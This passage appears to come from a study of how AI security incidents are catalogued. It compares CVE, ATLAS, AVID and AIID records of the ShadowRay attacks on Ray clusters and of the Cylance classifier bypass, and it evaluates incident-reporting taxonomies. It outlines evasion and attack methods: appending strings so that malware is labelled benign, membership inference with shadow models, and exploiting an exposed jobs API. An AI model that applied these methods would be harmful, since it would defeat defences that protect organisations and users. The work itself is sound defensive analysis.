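This is a reasonable position, since plenty of software is safe only on a private network. But a Ray cluster could easily end up on a public one. According to Oligo, Ray's control panel accepted connections from every network its machine belonged to, and an official installation guide encouraged users to expose it. Industry experts Oligo consulted didn't know that the panel contained the Jobs API. Under the CVE Program's rules, insecure defaults should count as vulnerabilities, so Anyscale's argument is weaker for the default network setting than for the missing login check.

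### Two campaigns

Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, most of them with several machines, which is why its headline refers to "thousands" of servers. The victims included medical companies, video analytics companies and universities. Many clusters were running cryptocurrency miners. The clusters also held database passwords, keys to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack. Command histories showed that attackers had read files of scrambled passwords. Oligo described what an attacker could do with the tokens and the AI models, but did not report that anyone had done it.

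Oligo reported at least seven months of attacks, but the first miner it noticed dated from 21 February 2024. The earlier date, 5 September 2023, is when an address connected with that miner began accepting connections. A server can run for months before its owner uses it against a particular target, so this is weak evidence that attacks began before the flaw became public in November 2023.

Oligo also estimated that the machines at risk were worth almost a billion dollars. That figure is the price of computing power that attackers might have controlled, not a financial loss. Oligo quotes rental prices of up to $858,480 a year for one machine, and at that price, renting about 1,165 machines for a year would total a billion dollars. Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation, according to TechTarget. Both accounts can be true, because a company that finds a miner on its cluster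 has little reason to tell the framework's maker.

Twenty months later, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a second campaign, in which different attackers had exploited the same flaw, possibly since September 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz, who work at Oligo, reported the attackers' account to the code-hosting site GitLab, which removed it on 5 November 2025. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub. A week later they lost their repository there and opened another the same day. Comments in their code suggested that a language model had written some of it.

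Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. Some were researchers' decoys, and only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, so the figure isn't a count of victims. They call the growth tenfold in one caption, but a rise from a few thousand would be much larger. They also write that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed", which comes close to conceding Anyscale's point.

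### The disputed CVE record

MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) is tagged "disputed", and its description includes Anyscale's view that the report is "irrelevant". The tag means that somebody contests the record, but the CVE Program takes no position on who is right.

Oligo reported that many scanning tools ignore disputed records. The flaw was also missing from Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV), a Google service that such tools use. The Record repeated Oligo's explanation that the dispute had kept the flaw out of several databases.

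The tag may not be the only reason scanners missed the flaw. CVEfeed's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a change history of the record, shows that the tag was added on 21 March 2024, the month of Oligo's report and almost four months after the record was published. If the date is right, scanners that missed the flaw before then must have missed it for another reason. One possible reason is GitHub's slow review of its own advisory, which OSV copies as *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023). GitHub published the advisory on the same day as the CVE record but didn't review it until 30 September 2025. OSV now also has a separate entry for the flaw, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), marked as disputed.

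The "disputed" tag also doesn't reliably show which flaws remain unfixed. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48023* covers another Ray flaw reported at the same time. It has the same tag and much the same note, although that flaw was one of the four that Anyscale fixed. A scanner that skips every disputed record will also skip flaws that the vendor disputes but has not fixed.

Users who do find the record will struggle to tell whether it applies to them. MITRE, which assigned the identifier, entered "n/a" for vendor, product and version. CISA later added Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. GitHub's advisory covers every release up to 2.49.2, including version 2.9, which CISA's list omits. GitHub's upper limit doesn't correspond to a fix, either. Anyscale introduced an optional access token in version 2.52.0, and in May 2026 GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still listed no available solution.

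The weakness type CISA chose doesn't fit either. It is CWE-918, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. That describes a different vulnerability, CVE-2023-48023, while the problem with the Jobs API is that it didn't require users to log in. The severity score of 9.8 is easier to defend, since it uses the same values as React2Shell's except for an unchanged scope.

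The most serious gap is in the information about attacks. CISA's entry lists exploitation as "poc", meaning that a proof of concept exists, in an assessment dated 29 March 2024. CISA last updated its part of the record that June, after Oligo had described hundreds of compromised clusters. Anyone who used this field alone to identify exploited vulnerabilities would miss ShadowRay.

### A second identifier, and its rejection

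On 26 November 2025 the security company VulnCheck, a CNA, issued CVE-2025-34351 for Ray 2.52.0 because its token check was off by default. Anyscale planned to change that default in a later release. Within a week VulnCheck withdrew the identifier at the request of MITRE, which was acting as a supervising organisation under the CVE Program's dispute policy.

The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records two reasons for rejecting the identifier. The first was that the assignment "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". A later edit added that it conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. The second reason is sound, because two identifiers for one problem would cause confusion. The first is harder to accept. If Anyscale's security model settles the matter, the 2023 record describes no valid vulnerability either, yet it remains published.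 The first reason is also hard to reconcile with the rule on insecure defaults. By the same reasoning, a vendor could keep many flaws off the list by writing "use only on a private network" in its documentation.

The 2023 outcome seems better for defenders than the 2025 one. A disputed record gives them a name to search for and a warning to consider, while a rejected record no longer appears in the National Vulnerability Database's default search results.

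### The ATLAS case study

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that records both events and methods. It describes attacks in terms of tactics (an attacker's aims) and techniques (ways of achieving them). The July 2026 edition of its data file has 16 tactics, 14 of which have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on one.

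Case studies apply the technique codes to specific events. Outsiders can propose them, as the security company Trend Micro did with a study of an attack on cloud AI infrastructure. MITRE labels each case an "incident" or an "exercise", and an incident doesn't have to cause harm. One incident involved malware carrying a prompt injection aimed at AI-based virus detectors, although the injection failed on every model researchers tried. A case also doesn't need a CVE record. In one exercise, researchers extracted login tokens from the desktop versions of three AI assistants, and Microsoft replied that the attack didn't cross a security boundary that would justify a CVE identifier.

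MITRE (2024) highlighted ShadowRay in a release of new case studies on 30 September 2024. The case, AML.CS0023, has seven steps.

| Technique code | Attacker's aim | Evidence given in the case study |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0006 | Find exposed servers | None |
| AML.T0049 | Get in | None |
| AML.T0035 | Collect models and data | Companies' AI work running on exposed clusters |
| AML.T0055 | Collect passwords and keys | Keys and tokens stored on the clusters |
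| AML.T0025 | Take information out | Connections that gave attackers remote control |
| AML.T0010.003 | Reach further systems through altered models | None |
| AML.T0048.000 | Cause financial harm | Cryptocurrency miners |

This understates what Oligo found for the first two steps, since someone must have installed the miners. But the step about altered models describes what an attacker could do with a stolen Hugging Face token, and Oligo didn't report that anybody had done it. A researcher who counts technique codes across all the cases labelled "incident" would still count it as a real-world case of model tampering.

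The case mentions five vulnerabilities, according to PromptRiskDB's *ShadowRay*, an unofficial copy. The attacks that Oligo described used one of them, and the other four are presumably the rest of the group reported in 2023. Counting all five CVE records as "linked to real attacks" would make the total for this case five times too high.

MITRE has a third record of ShadowRay, in ATT&CK. MITRE's *ShadowRay* lists it as campaign C0045, first seen in September 2023 and last seen in March 2024. The start date repeats Oligo's weakest inference without qualification, and the end date leaves out the second campaign. The events fit easily in a catalogue of ordinary attacks because nothing in the seven steps, apart from collecting and altering models, depends on the target being an AI system.

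### AVID's copy

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) falls between CVE and the incident collections. It accepts security, ethics and performance problems, and its identifiers distinguish vulnerabilities (V) from individual reports (R). AVID (2026) reproduces the CVE description of the Ray flaw as report AVID-2026-R1291 and adds a paragraph explaining that the flaw belongs in the database because Ray is a core framework for building and running AI systems. It classifies the flaw as S0100, "Software Vulnerability", and assigns it to the deployment stage of the AI lifecycle.

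AVID also copied "n/a" from MITRE's part of the CVE record into its own fields for developer, deployer and system. The text names both Anyscale and Ray, and CISA had supplied the product name two years earlier. Someone who filters AVID by developer won't find the entry.

| | CVE | ATLAS | AVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2023-48022 | AML.CS0023 | AVID-2026-R1291 |
| Subject | The flaw | The first campaign | The flaw |
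| Product field | "n/a" from MITRE, Ray from CISA | Ray | "n/a" |
| Classification | CWE-918 | Seven technique codes | S0100 |
| Severity | 9.8 | None | None |
| Exploitation | Proof of concept | At least seven months of attacks | Not stated |
| Victims | None | Several industries, no names | None |
| Links | ATLAS | Five CVE records | NVD and ATLAS |

The entries complement each other, and the links between them work. But everything they contain about the attacks comes from Oligo, a company that sells protection against such attacks, so the entries are not independent evidence of them.

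### Incidents defined by harm

The AI Incident Database (AIID) organizes its records around harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) names the CVE Program as an inspiration. AIID gives each incident a number that everyone can cite, as CVE does for vulnerabilities. Unlike CVE, it doesn't depend on a supplier or a CNA. Its editors compile each incident from reports that others have published, usually several per incident. In 2024 it had over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports.

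An AIID incident is an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Uber's self-driving cars running red lights without hitting anyone is an example of near harm. Dangers that haven't yet led to such an event are "issues", which the editors planned to merge with what the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls hazards. By these definitions, an exposed Ray server that no one has attacked is a hazard. It becomes an incident when an attacker runs a cryptocurrency miner on it, because someone else pays for the electricity and processors.

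It is doubtful that an AI system was "implicated" in ShadowRay, because the models on the Ray clusters did not malfunction and the attackers mainly wanted the hardware. AIID has nevertheless accepted a comparable case, incident 898 (linked from an ATLAS case study), in which thieves used stolen passwords to run hosted language models at other people's expense. ShadowRay would qualify on that precedent. However, the CVE, GitHub, GitLab and AVID records contain no link to an AIID incident, so a defender who starts from the CVE identifier can reach ATLAS directly but has to search AIID by name.

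Paeth and colleagues describe several problems that no amount of careful editing removes, and ShadowRay has most of them.

The first is dates, which can be hard to establish. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against thousands of families, and the editors couldn't establish when the faulty part came into use or when the harm to the families ended. ShadowRay might have begun in September 2023 or in February 2024. ATLAS partly addresses this with a field that records whether a date is accurate to the day, the month or only the year. ATT&CK's "first seen" field gives a month but doesn't indicate how certain it is.

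Incidents are also hard to count, because a widely used system can fail many people in the same way and published accounts often group the cases without the detail needed to separate them. AIID's editors proposed "variants" for events with the same cause, similar harm and the same AI system as a known incident. This works for a chatbot that repeats one mistake, but ShadowRay's victims shared a framework and ran different models, so it's unclear whether they had "the same system". The first campaign could count as one incident, as hundreds if each cluster is counted, or as thousands if each server is. The second campaign used the same flaw but involved different attackers, so it might be a variant of the first or a new incident.

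Harm is also uncertain, and the editors consider some uncertainty unavoidable when the evidence is incomplete public reports. AIID lets researchers add their own classifications to its incidents. One, from CSET, separates harm that has occurred from harm that may follow. Another covers the technical causes of failure and labels them as known or only likely. Labels like these would have distinguished the processing power stolen in ShadowRay from the hypothetical altering of models. But experts need time to apply them, and in 2024 only 214 incidents had the CSET classification and 188 had the one for technical causes, each well under a third of the database.

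AIID has since doubled in size. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) puts it at more than 1,500 entries in July 2026. The database still has no systematic links to CVE and still depends on what others publish.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is a similar but larger collection, with more than 16,600 entries, eleven times as many as AIID. It indexes similar public reports by different methods, and it doesn't link to CVE either. The OECD classes actual harm as an incident and potential harm as a hazard, a distinction that also underlies its separate reporting framework. The monitor's size may make it better for following trends in coverage, but it isn't evidence that eleven times as much harm has occurred within its scope. The number of entries depends at least as much on what is counted as one entry as on how wide the search is.

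### Nine collections, few first-hand reports

Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections while designing their own taxonomy of AI security incidents. Besides those above, they included Huntr, where researchers report flaws in AI software; the AI Risk Database; a set of political deepfakes; LVE, a repository of language model vulnerabilities; and a study in which Kathrin Grosse and colleagues gathered anonymous accounts of incidents.

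| Collection | Entries, July 2026 | Sources | Links to CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | over 16,600 | Media, research papers | No |
| Huntr | over 2,300 | Registered users | Yes |
| AI Risk Database | over 2,000 | Registered users | Yes |
| AVID | over 1,500 | Media, research papers | Yes |
| AIID | over 1,500 | Media, research papers | No |
| Political deepfakes | 200 | Media | No |
| LVE | 136 | Media, research papers, registered users | No |
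| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Anonymous reports | No |
| ATLAS case studies | 31 | Media, research papers | Yes |

The four collections that link to CVE mostly cover vulnerabilities or attack methods, and the two big collections of harmful events don't link to it. Anyone checking whether a particular flaw has hurt people therefore has to match the records by hand, which for ShadowRay requires knowing that nickname.

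The figure of 31 ATLAS case studies looks like an older count, because ATLAS's July 2026 file numbers them up to at least 44. AVID's entry for the Ray flaw is number 1291 for 2026, which suggests that most of AVID's 1,500 entries date from 2026, if AVID numbers its reports in order. Many of those entries could be copied from CVE records, as this one was. AVID would then be a convenient index of AI-related vulnerabilities but would add few new facts about them.

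A more basic limitation, which Bieringer and colleagues found, is that most of the collections rely on public accounts by third parties. Registered users send reports to three of the collections, but someone who finds and submits a flaw is usually not the victim of an attack. The one collection built from anonymous reports has 32 entries. The news media prefer good stories, and security companies have reason to publicise attacks that help sell a product. If an attacker quietly copied a model from a private cluster, the incident would probably not appear in any of the nine collections.

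### Confidential sharing

Companies might disclose more if their reports weren't public. In October 2024 MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing, which lets organisations report attacks or accidents involving their AI systems. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the reports with a group of trusted contributors, an approach borrowed from confidential exchanges in computer security and aviation. The effort may deter some people, because MITRE's ATLAS form was the longest of those that Longpre and colleagues compared.

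The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, similar to the sharing groups that banks, hospitals and other sectors already have. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, and it would share information about threats to AI systems across critical infrastructure. The plan included no opening date and no proposal for a public database.

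As of late 2026, there is little public evidence of what either scheme has produced. Neither appears among the nine collections, and Bieringer and colleagues mention MITRE's only as an announced initiative. MITRE's visible output is ATLAS. Cunningham (2026) reported in May that work with industry had added techniques, defences and case studies to ATLAS, along with a filter that separates techniques seen in real attacks from those shown only in research or exercises. These additions are useful, but they don't show how many victims have used the confidential channel. When Oligo described the second ShadowRay campaign, four months after the Action Plan, the public account again came from a security company.

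Such schemes are partly meant to keep reports confidential, so their silence doesn't mean they have failed. They could still publish a yearly count of reports, broken down by type of attack and by whether a CVE record existed, without exposing anyone. That would show whether victims are coming forward. The people best placed to know when the attackers arrived and whether they used the tokens they found are the owners of the Ray clusters, whose logs may show both.

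## A taxonomy built with practitioners: separate, linked records for vulnerabilities and incidents

Outsiders wrote almost everything in the databases about ShadowRay, and each database had different fields. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections and found few first-hand reports. They have designed a set of questions that an attacked organisation could answer itself. They first posted the questions in December 2024 and have revised them since, and ETSI, a European standards body, has based a report format on them.

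The researchers first asked twelve people what they would want in a report of an AI security incident. The twelve worked in AI red teaming (attacking AI systems to expose their flaws), the security industry, AI governance and market oversight. Four of the researchers compared the answers with existing databases and model cards, and merged requests that overlapped. For instance, they combined requests about whether the developer had reused somebody else's model with requests about the supply chain. The researchers then sent a draft to the same experts and some new ones, and made no significant changes in response to their comments.

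Six of the twelve experts asked for the type of model, and the same number asked for the attacker's intent. Three asked for the exact version, two asked about the supply chain, and one asked about hardware. Judging by their jobs, most of them were more likely to read incident reports than to write them, which may explain why the list is so thorough.

### One record for the flaw and another for the event

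The first version was a single form, with a field showing whether the entry described a flaw found in testing or an attack on a working system. The current version has two forms. A vulnerability record describes a model and a way to attack it, and an incident record describes what happened on a particular occasion. Each has a field for the identifiers of related records of the other kind.

One vulnerability can lead to several incidents, as React2Shell led to dozens, and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. By Ravia's count, a data theft using the EchoLeak method would have involved three.

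These links make some counting mistakes easier to avoid. Suppose vulnerability A contributed to incidents 1 and 2, and vulnerability B contributed to incidents 2 and 3. Each vulnerability record lists two incidents, but there are only three incidents in total because both records list incident 2. If every incident has its own identifier, a program can count each one once.

The design has two weak points. Each link appears in both records, so an editor who updates only one record makes them inconsistent. Database designers usually avoid this by storing the links in a separate list. A link is also a claim about what caused the incident, but the forms have no field for how certain the reporter is. A confidence level, like the one GCVE attaches to claims of exploitation, would let editors distinguish the one vulnerability that attackers are known to have used in ShadowRay from the other four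 in MITRE's case study.

### A malware detector with a weakness for one game

One case that Bieringer and colleagues cite is a bypass of CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product then owned by BlackBerry that uses a neural network to label programs as malicious or benign. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney company Skylight Cyber worked out which features of a file influenced the label. In their announcement, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database, they describe a strong bias towards a particular game. They added selected strings (pieces of text inside a program file) to the end of malicious files. The malware itself stayed the same, but its score improved enough to avoid detection. By their count, this worked for all of the ten leading malware programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a sample of 384.

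The two men published their method on 18 July without warning the company. Ashkenazy explained in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that they "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability". Three days later BlackBerry (2019) replied that the bypass was not universal and affected only one of the product's anti-malware components. It had added tamper checks to the parser, which extracts features from a file, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

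CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) followed on 1 August. It gives the bypass a success rate of about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests, and notes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

### The vulnerability record

The vulnerability form has 17 fields in three parts: general information (V1), the model and the attack (V2), and comments (V3). The last column of the table below draws on accounts by CERT/CC, BlackBerry, SearchSecurity and AVID.

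| Field | Purpose | Entry for the Cylance bypass |
|---|---|---|
| V1.1 Identifier | Gives the record a unique number | For the database to assign |
| V1.2 Reporter | Names the reporter, or a pseudonym | Ashkenazy and Zini |
| V1.3 Organisation | Names the reporter's organisation | Skylight Cyber |
| V1.4 Date | Gives a date or an interval | 18 July 2019 (publication) |
| V1.5 Caused incidents | Links to incident records | **Empty** |
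| V2.1 Model type | Describes the kind of model | Neural network that classifies files |
| V2.2 Model version | Identifies the exact model | **Empty** |
| V2.3 Model specification | Points to weights, files or a model card | **Empty** |
| V2.4 Intended use | States what the supplier built it for | Separating malicious from benign programs |
| V2.5 Data | Traces the training data and any changes to it | **Empty** |
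| V2.6 Weights | Names any earlier model it derives from | **Empty** |
| V2.7 Code | Lists the public code behind it | **Empty** |
| V2.8 Hardware | Shows whether the machine played a part | **Empty** |
| V2.9 System prompt | Gives a generative model's standing instructions | Not applicable |
| V2.10 Attack | Names the method or tool | Adding selected strings to malware |
| V2.11 Model only | Shows whether the attack targets the model alone | Probably yes |
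| V3.1 Comments | Holds anything else | Success rate of 85%, or 50% according to Cylance |

Six of the eleven fields in the middle part are empty. The most awkward gap is the missing version. BlackBerry wrote that it was on its sixth generation of models but did not say which generation had the flaw. CERT/CC could identify the affected product only by date, as anything before 21 July 2019.

The three supply-chain fields matter because flaws can spread through shared parts. If Cylance had trained its model on a purchased collection of labelled files, other buyers of that collection might have models with the same bias. Outsiders cannot check this from the public accounts.

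The form also has no fields for the supplier, the severity of the flaw or the repair, which a customer would look for first, and the product's name has to go under the model's version or specification. The lack of a repair field matters here because CERT/CC and BlackBerry described the repair slightly differently. CERT/CC said that any product that had connected to Cylance's services since 21 July should have received the patch. BlackBerry wrote that it had fixed the scoring on its own servers and would update the software on customers' machines over the next few days, so some machines may have stayed exposed after the date in CERT/CC's note. CERT/CC also expected the remaining features to leave attackers plenty of opportunities. All of this would have to go under comments.

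AVID (2023) covers the same case in its record AVID-2023-V004, which has the opposite problem. The record has a field for the developer, but the field is blank, and the names of two Cylance products appear under "deployer" instead.

### The incident record

The public accounts describe no attack on a customer, so an incident record could only cover the researchers' own test. The form has 18 fields in four parts: general information (I1), the circumstances (I2), the consequences (I3), and links and comments (I4).

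| Field | Purpose | Entry for the Skylight test |
|---|---|---|
| I1.1–I1.3 Identifier, reporter, organisation | As in the vulnerability record | As in the vulnerability record |
| I1.4 Date | Gives the date of the event | July 2019, exact days **empty** |
| I1.5 Associated vulnerabilities | Links to the likely causes | The record above |
| I2.1 Physical domain | Shows whether the AI acts on objects or people | No |
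| I2.2 Lifecycle stage | Places the event between design and retirement | Operation |
| I2.3 Actual use | Describes any departure from the intended use | None |
| I2.4 Access | States who could reach the model, inputs and data | Researchers could download the product; the rest **empty** |
| I2.5 Security measures | Lists defences, and whether the attack got round them | Memory, script and device controls; effect on the altered files **empty** |
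| I2.6 Fail-safe measures | Describes what happens when the AI fails | **Empty** |
| I2.7 Attacker's intent | Gives evidence that somebody targeted the AI | Deliberate, for research |
| I3.1 Regulatory violation | Names any law, standard or policy broken | **Empty** |
| I3.2 Resulting harm | Describes harm to anyone involved | None known |
| I3.3 Security impact | Names the security property affected | Integrity: malware labelled benign |
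| I3.4 Generalisation | Assesses whether other systems are at risk | Probably other AI-based antivirus products |
| I4.1 Links | Points to the same or similar cases | CERT/CC, AVID and AI Incident Database entries |
| I4.2 Comments | Holds anything else | None |

The fields for access and defences are the best part of the form, because they show other companies which precautions failed. In the designers' sample answer, a developer had trained a model to resist altered inputs in which no single value changes by more than a set amount. The attacker limited the overall size of the alteration instead, so some values could change by more than that. An engineer who reads this knows what to test next. For the Cylance product, the public accounts list other defences but don't establish whether they would have stopped the altered malware, which was the main point in dispute between the researchers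 and the company.

The intent field doesn't distinguish a researcher from a thief, since both target the AI deliberately and would get a "yes". The first version had a field for flaws found in testing, which would have separated them. Because vulnerabilities and incidents now have separate forms, the designers may have expected a researcher's finding to need only a vulnerability record.

The entry under generalisation is a prediction. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that products from Deep Instinct and Endgame might be vulnerable to the same process, though probably not to exactly the same method. He thought products from Symantec and Trend Micro relied too little on AI to be at risk. He had tried to obtain CrowdStrike's product for the study but found it harder to get, so the pair reported testing only Cylance's.

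A separate field for the security impact could prevent reports from overstating what an attack does. The version of CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019) first emailed on 2 August warned that an attacker could "take control of an affected system". The current web page warns that an attacker could bypass the detector, which doesn't give control by itself, since the attacker still has to get the malware onto the machine and run it. Having to choose between confidentiality, integrity and availability would have made the reporter think about what the strings did.

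### Harm as a condition

Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as an event, circumstance or series of events that meets two conditions. It must affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, and it must lead to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
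- harm to property, communities or the environment

They took the kinds of harm from the OECD's definition of an AI incident. NIST's definition of a security incident does not require harm, and an imminent threat is enough. Some ordinary cases therefore count as incidents under one definition but not the other.

| Event | NIST | Bieringer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a company's private model | Incident | Incident, because of the intellectual property |
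| An attack takes a chatbot offline for an hour and nobody suffers a loss | Incident | Not an incident |
| Altered malware fools the AI detector, but another defence stops it | Incident | Not an incident |
| A medical model makes a mistake with no attacker involved, and a patient suffers | Usually not an incident | Incident, if read literally |

The last row follows from their definition of integrity, "property of accuracy and completeness", which they take from an international standard. A wrong diagnosis is inaccurate, so it affects integrity, and it can injure someone. The definition doesn't mention an attacker. The intent field can separate attacks from accidents, which is the reason Bieringer and colleagues gave in the first version for including it. But someone deciding what to report from the definition alone could file every harmful error as a security incident.

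The definition deliberately requires harm. The first version also covered "potential" effects, but the researchers suggested that a later one might be limited to identified harm. A narrower definition keeps the collection in line with the OECD's, and flaws that haven't hurt anyone can still be recorded as vulnerabilities.

However, the taxonomy doesn't record near misses as incidents. If fifty attackers try a known prompt injection and other defences stop them all, the vulnerability record has an empty list of incidents. A defender would want to know about the fifty attempts, because the next one might succeed. The harm requirement is also hard to apply at the time of reporting. A company that finds an intruder in its systems often doesn't know yet what the intruder took or who will be harmed. It would be simpler to drop harm from the definition of an incident and enter "none" or "unknown"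 in the form's existing harm field.

### How consistently people fill in the forms

Three of the researchers first used a draft of the taxonomy to code 16 incidents from existing databases. Their answers were mostly consistent, but they disagreed about the type of harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other systems, which they knew of no standard way to assess.

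In a later test, three coders described the same five incidents. Bieringer and colleagues compared the topics in their answers with the Jaccard index, which measures how far two sets overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The top of the fraction is the number of topics in both sets, and the bottom is the number in at least one. Suppose two people code the Cylance bypass as follows.

| Topic | Coder A | Coder B |
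|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Yes | Yes |
| Malware detection | Yes | Yes |
| Added strings | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of integrity | Yes | Yes |
| Other products at risk | Yes | Yes |
| Product easy to download | Yes | No |
| Other defences in the product | No | Yes |

They share five topics out of seven, so the index is 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71. This was also the average in the real test, where scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. When ChatGPT did the coding, agreement fell to about 0.55, and Bieringer and colleagues concluded that automated coding was of limited use.

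The gap between people and ChatGPT is smaller than the two scores suggest. If two coders each list ten topics, a score of 0.71 means that they share about eight, and a score of 0.55 means about seven. This kind of index also doesn't distinguish a topic that ChatGPT missed from one that it invented, and an invented topic would do more damage in a database. Newer language models might do better.

Five incidents are too few for a precise estimate. If one incident had scored 0.30 instead of 0.71, the average would have dropped to 0.63, halfway to ChatGPT's score. The average also combines easy fields with hard ones, so coders could agree well overall and still disagree about harm.

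Agreement also doesn't show that the records are accurate. Three people who had read only CISA's first email about Cylance might all have written that attackers could take control of the machine, and they would have scored 1.0 for agreement. The test gives reasonable evidence that people who read the same account will record similar things. It can't show that victims would complete the forms or that anybody would be safer as a result, because the coders worked from existing accounts.

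### Length, secrecy and agents

Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that people may find the questions a bureaucratic burden. They call the list ideal rather than minimal, let reporters skip any question, and suggest copying model details from the model card. Linked records can add to the work. An incident with three vulnerabilities, such as a theft by the EchoLeak method, would need one incident record and three vulnerability records, or 69 fields in all. FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues' reporting system, has at most 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory. The taxonomy needs a similarly small core, and Bieringer and colleagues say they are open to discussing one.

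Trade secrets are harder to deal with. An attack is easiest to reproduce with the model's weights, which many companies will not release. Bieringer and colleagues suggest leaving out the weights and giving an exact version number, so that readers can refer to a model without having a copy. A trusted third party could also hold the confidential material. Either method could work, but both depend on the supplier, and in the Cylance case even the version number is missing.

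The designers also say that their taxonomy doesn't yet handle AI agents or systems that combine several models. For now, they suggest answering the questions about the model once for each system involved. For an assistant with three models, that would mean filling in the eleven V2 fields three times. The answers would describe each model but not how the models interact. If one model summarises an attacker's email and passes the summary to another that can send money, an investigator needs to know about the link between the two.

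The taxonomy excludes attacks that only use AI as a tool. This makes sense when a criminal has a chatbot write malware, since nobody has attacked the chatbot. The forms have no field for the attacker's identity, although Bieringer and colleagues think this information would be valuable in the long run.

### Fifteen elements for a vulnerability database

In *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024, published in the magazine *Computer* in 2026), Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli propose a shorter list of 15 elements that covers only vulnerabilities. The list is part of a planned AI Vulnerability Database, which would work like the National Vulnerability Database and have its own "AI-CVE" identifiers. Suppliers, researchers and bug bounty providers would assign these identifiers, as CNAs assign CVE identifiers now.

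| Information | Bieringer and colleagues | Fazelnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and affected products | No separate fields | Two elements |
| Type of weakness | No field | A new catalogue, AI-CWE |
| Severity | No field | A score, with no settled method |
| Repair | No field | Mitigation and status |
| Origin of data, weights and code | Three fields | A separate bill of materials |
| Defences in place | Two fields | No element |
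| Harm from an actual attack | A field in the incident record | No element |
| Related incidents | Linked records | No element |

The two lists complement each other. A customer could use the elements from Fazelnia and colleagues to decide whether and how to act, while an investigator would learn more about what went wrong from the forms by Bieringer and colleagues.

The bill of materials lists what went into an AI system, including the source of its data, its base model and the software it depends on. It extends a practice already used for ordinary software. If suppliers published these lists, reporters wouldn't have to research the supply chain after every incident, and people could search for all the products that contain a tainted dataset. The proposed version also covers carbon emissions and ethical standards, which would make it longer without helping anyone trace a vulnerability.

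Fazelnia and colleagues fill in a record for a membership inference attack, which reveals whether a particular person's data was in a model's training set. The attacker trains several "shadow" models on similar data, knowing which examples each was trained on. Models tend to respond differently to examples from their training set, often with more confidence. The attacker trains another model to recognise that difference and applies it to the target's answers. The suggested remedies include showing only the most likely answers and rounding the confidence scores. Similarly, Proofpoint's customers could stop the copying of their email filter by hiding its scores.

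The example also shows how easily such a record can go wrong. It covers machine-learning services from Google and Amazon but names Facebook as the model's creator. It gives a report date of March 2024 for an attack that Reza Shokri and colleagues published in 2017. It rates the severity as "critical", at 9.0 out of 10, although Fazelnia and colleagues say elsewhere that a reliable method for scoring AI vulnerabilities still needs research. Mistakes like these matter more in a database, where a program may act on the fields without anyone reading the text.

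They also overstate the need for a new catalogue of weaknesses, arguing that AI has no equivalent of CWE. Their sample entry, "Inadequate Input Filtering", is about systems that small changes to an input can mislead. CWE already has an entry for much the same weakness, as GCVE's *CWE-1039* shows. Adding to CWE would probably be more useful than creating a second catalogue, because CVE records already refer to CWE.

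### Whether the old processes can adapt

In August 2025 Bieringer and colleagues published a revision with the stronger claim that attempts to adapt existing disclosure processes to AI will fail. They had earlier cited Fazelnia and colleagues as an example of the opposing view that AI reports belong in the CVE Program. Fazelnia and colleagues actually propose a separate database, but they do want to keep most of the process around it.

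The claim needs several premises, and some are better supported than others. AI systems certainly can fail because of their data and weights as well as their code. BlackBerry, for example, had to remove features from its model and change the parser. But two-thirds of the AI-related records that Maugeri's language models identified on the CVE list described ordinary software flaws.

Whether a useful report must also include details about the data and weights depends on who reads it. The supplier already has these details, and a customer mainly needs the product, the date and the remedy. The details are most useful to developers of similar systems, who need to know whether their own models share the problem.

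Bieringer and colleagues object that CVE is too general and doesn't account for companies withholding their data and models. The empty fields in the Cylance record confirm that companies withhold this information, but those fields are also empty on the new form. A company that won't reveal its training data to the CVE Program has no more reason to reveal it to another database. Bieringer and colleagues accept that CVE could be usable if regulators forced companies to disclose this information, so the obstacle is secrecy rather than the format.

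The weakest premise is that the existing processes can't change enough. The CVE Program already has a tag for hosted services and a rule against refusing an identifier on the grounds that a product uses AI, and CWE has an entry for prompt injection. Piao and colleagues describe a "first wave" of companies adapting their disclosure practices to AI, though most of the policies they studied still don't mention AI vulnerabilities.

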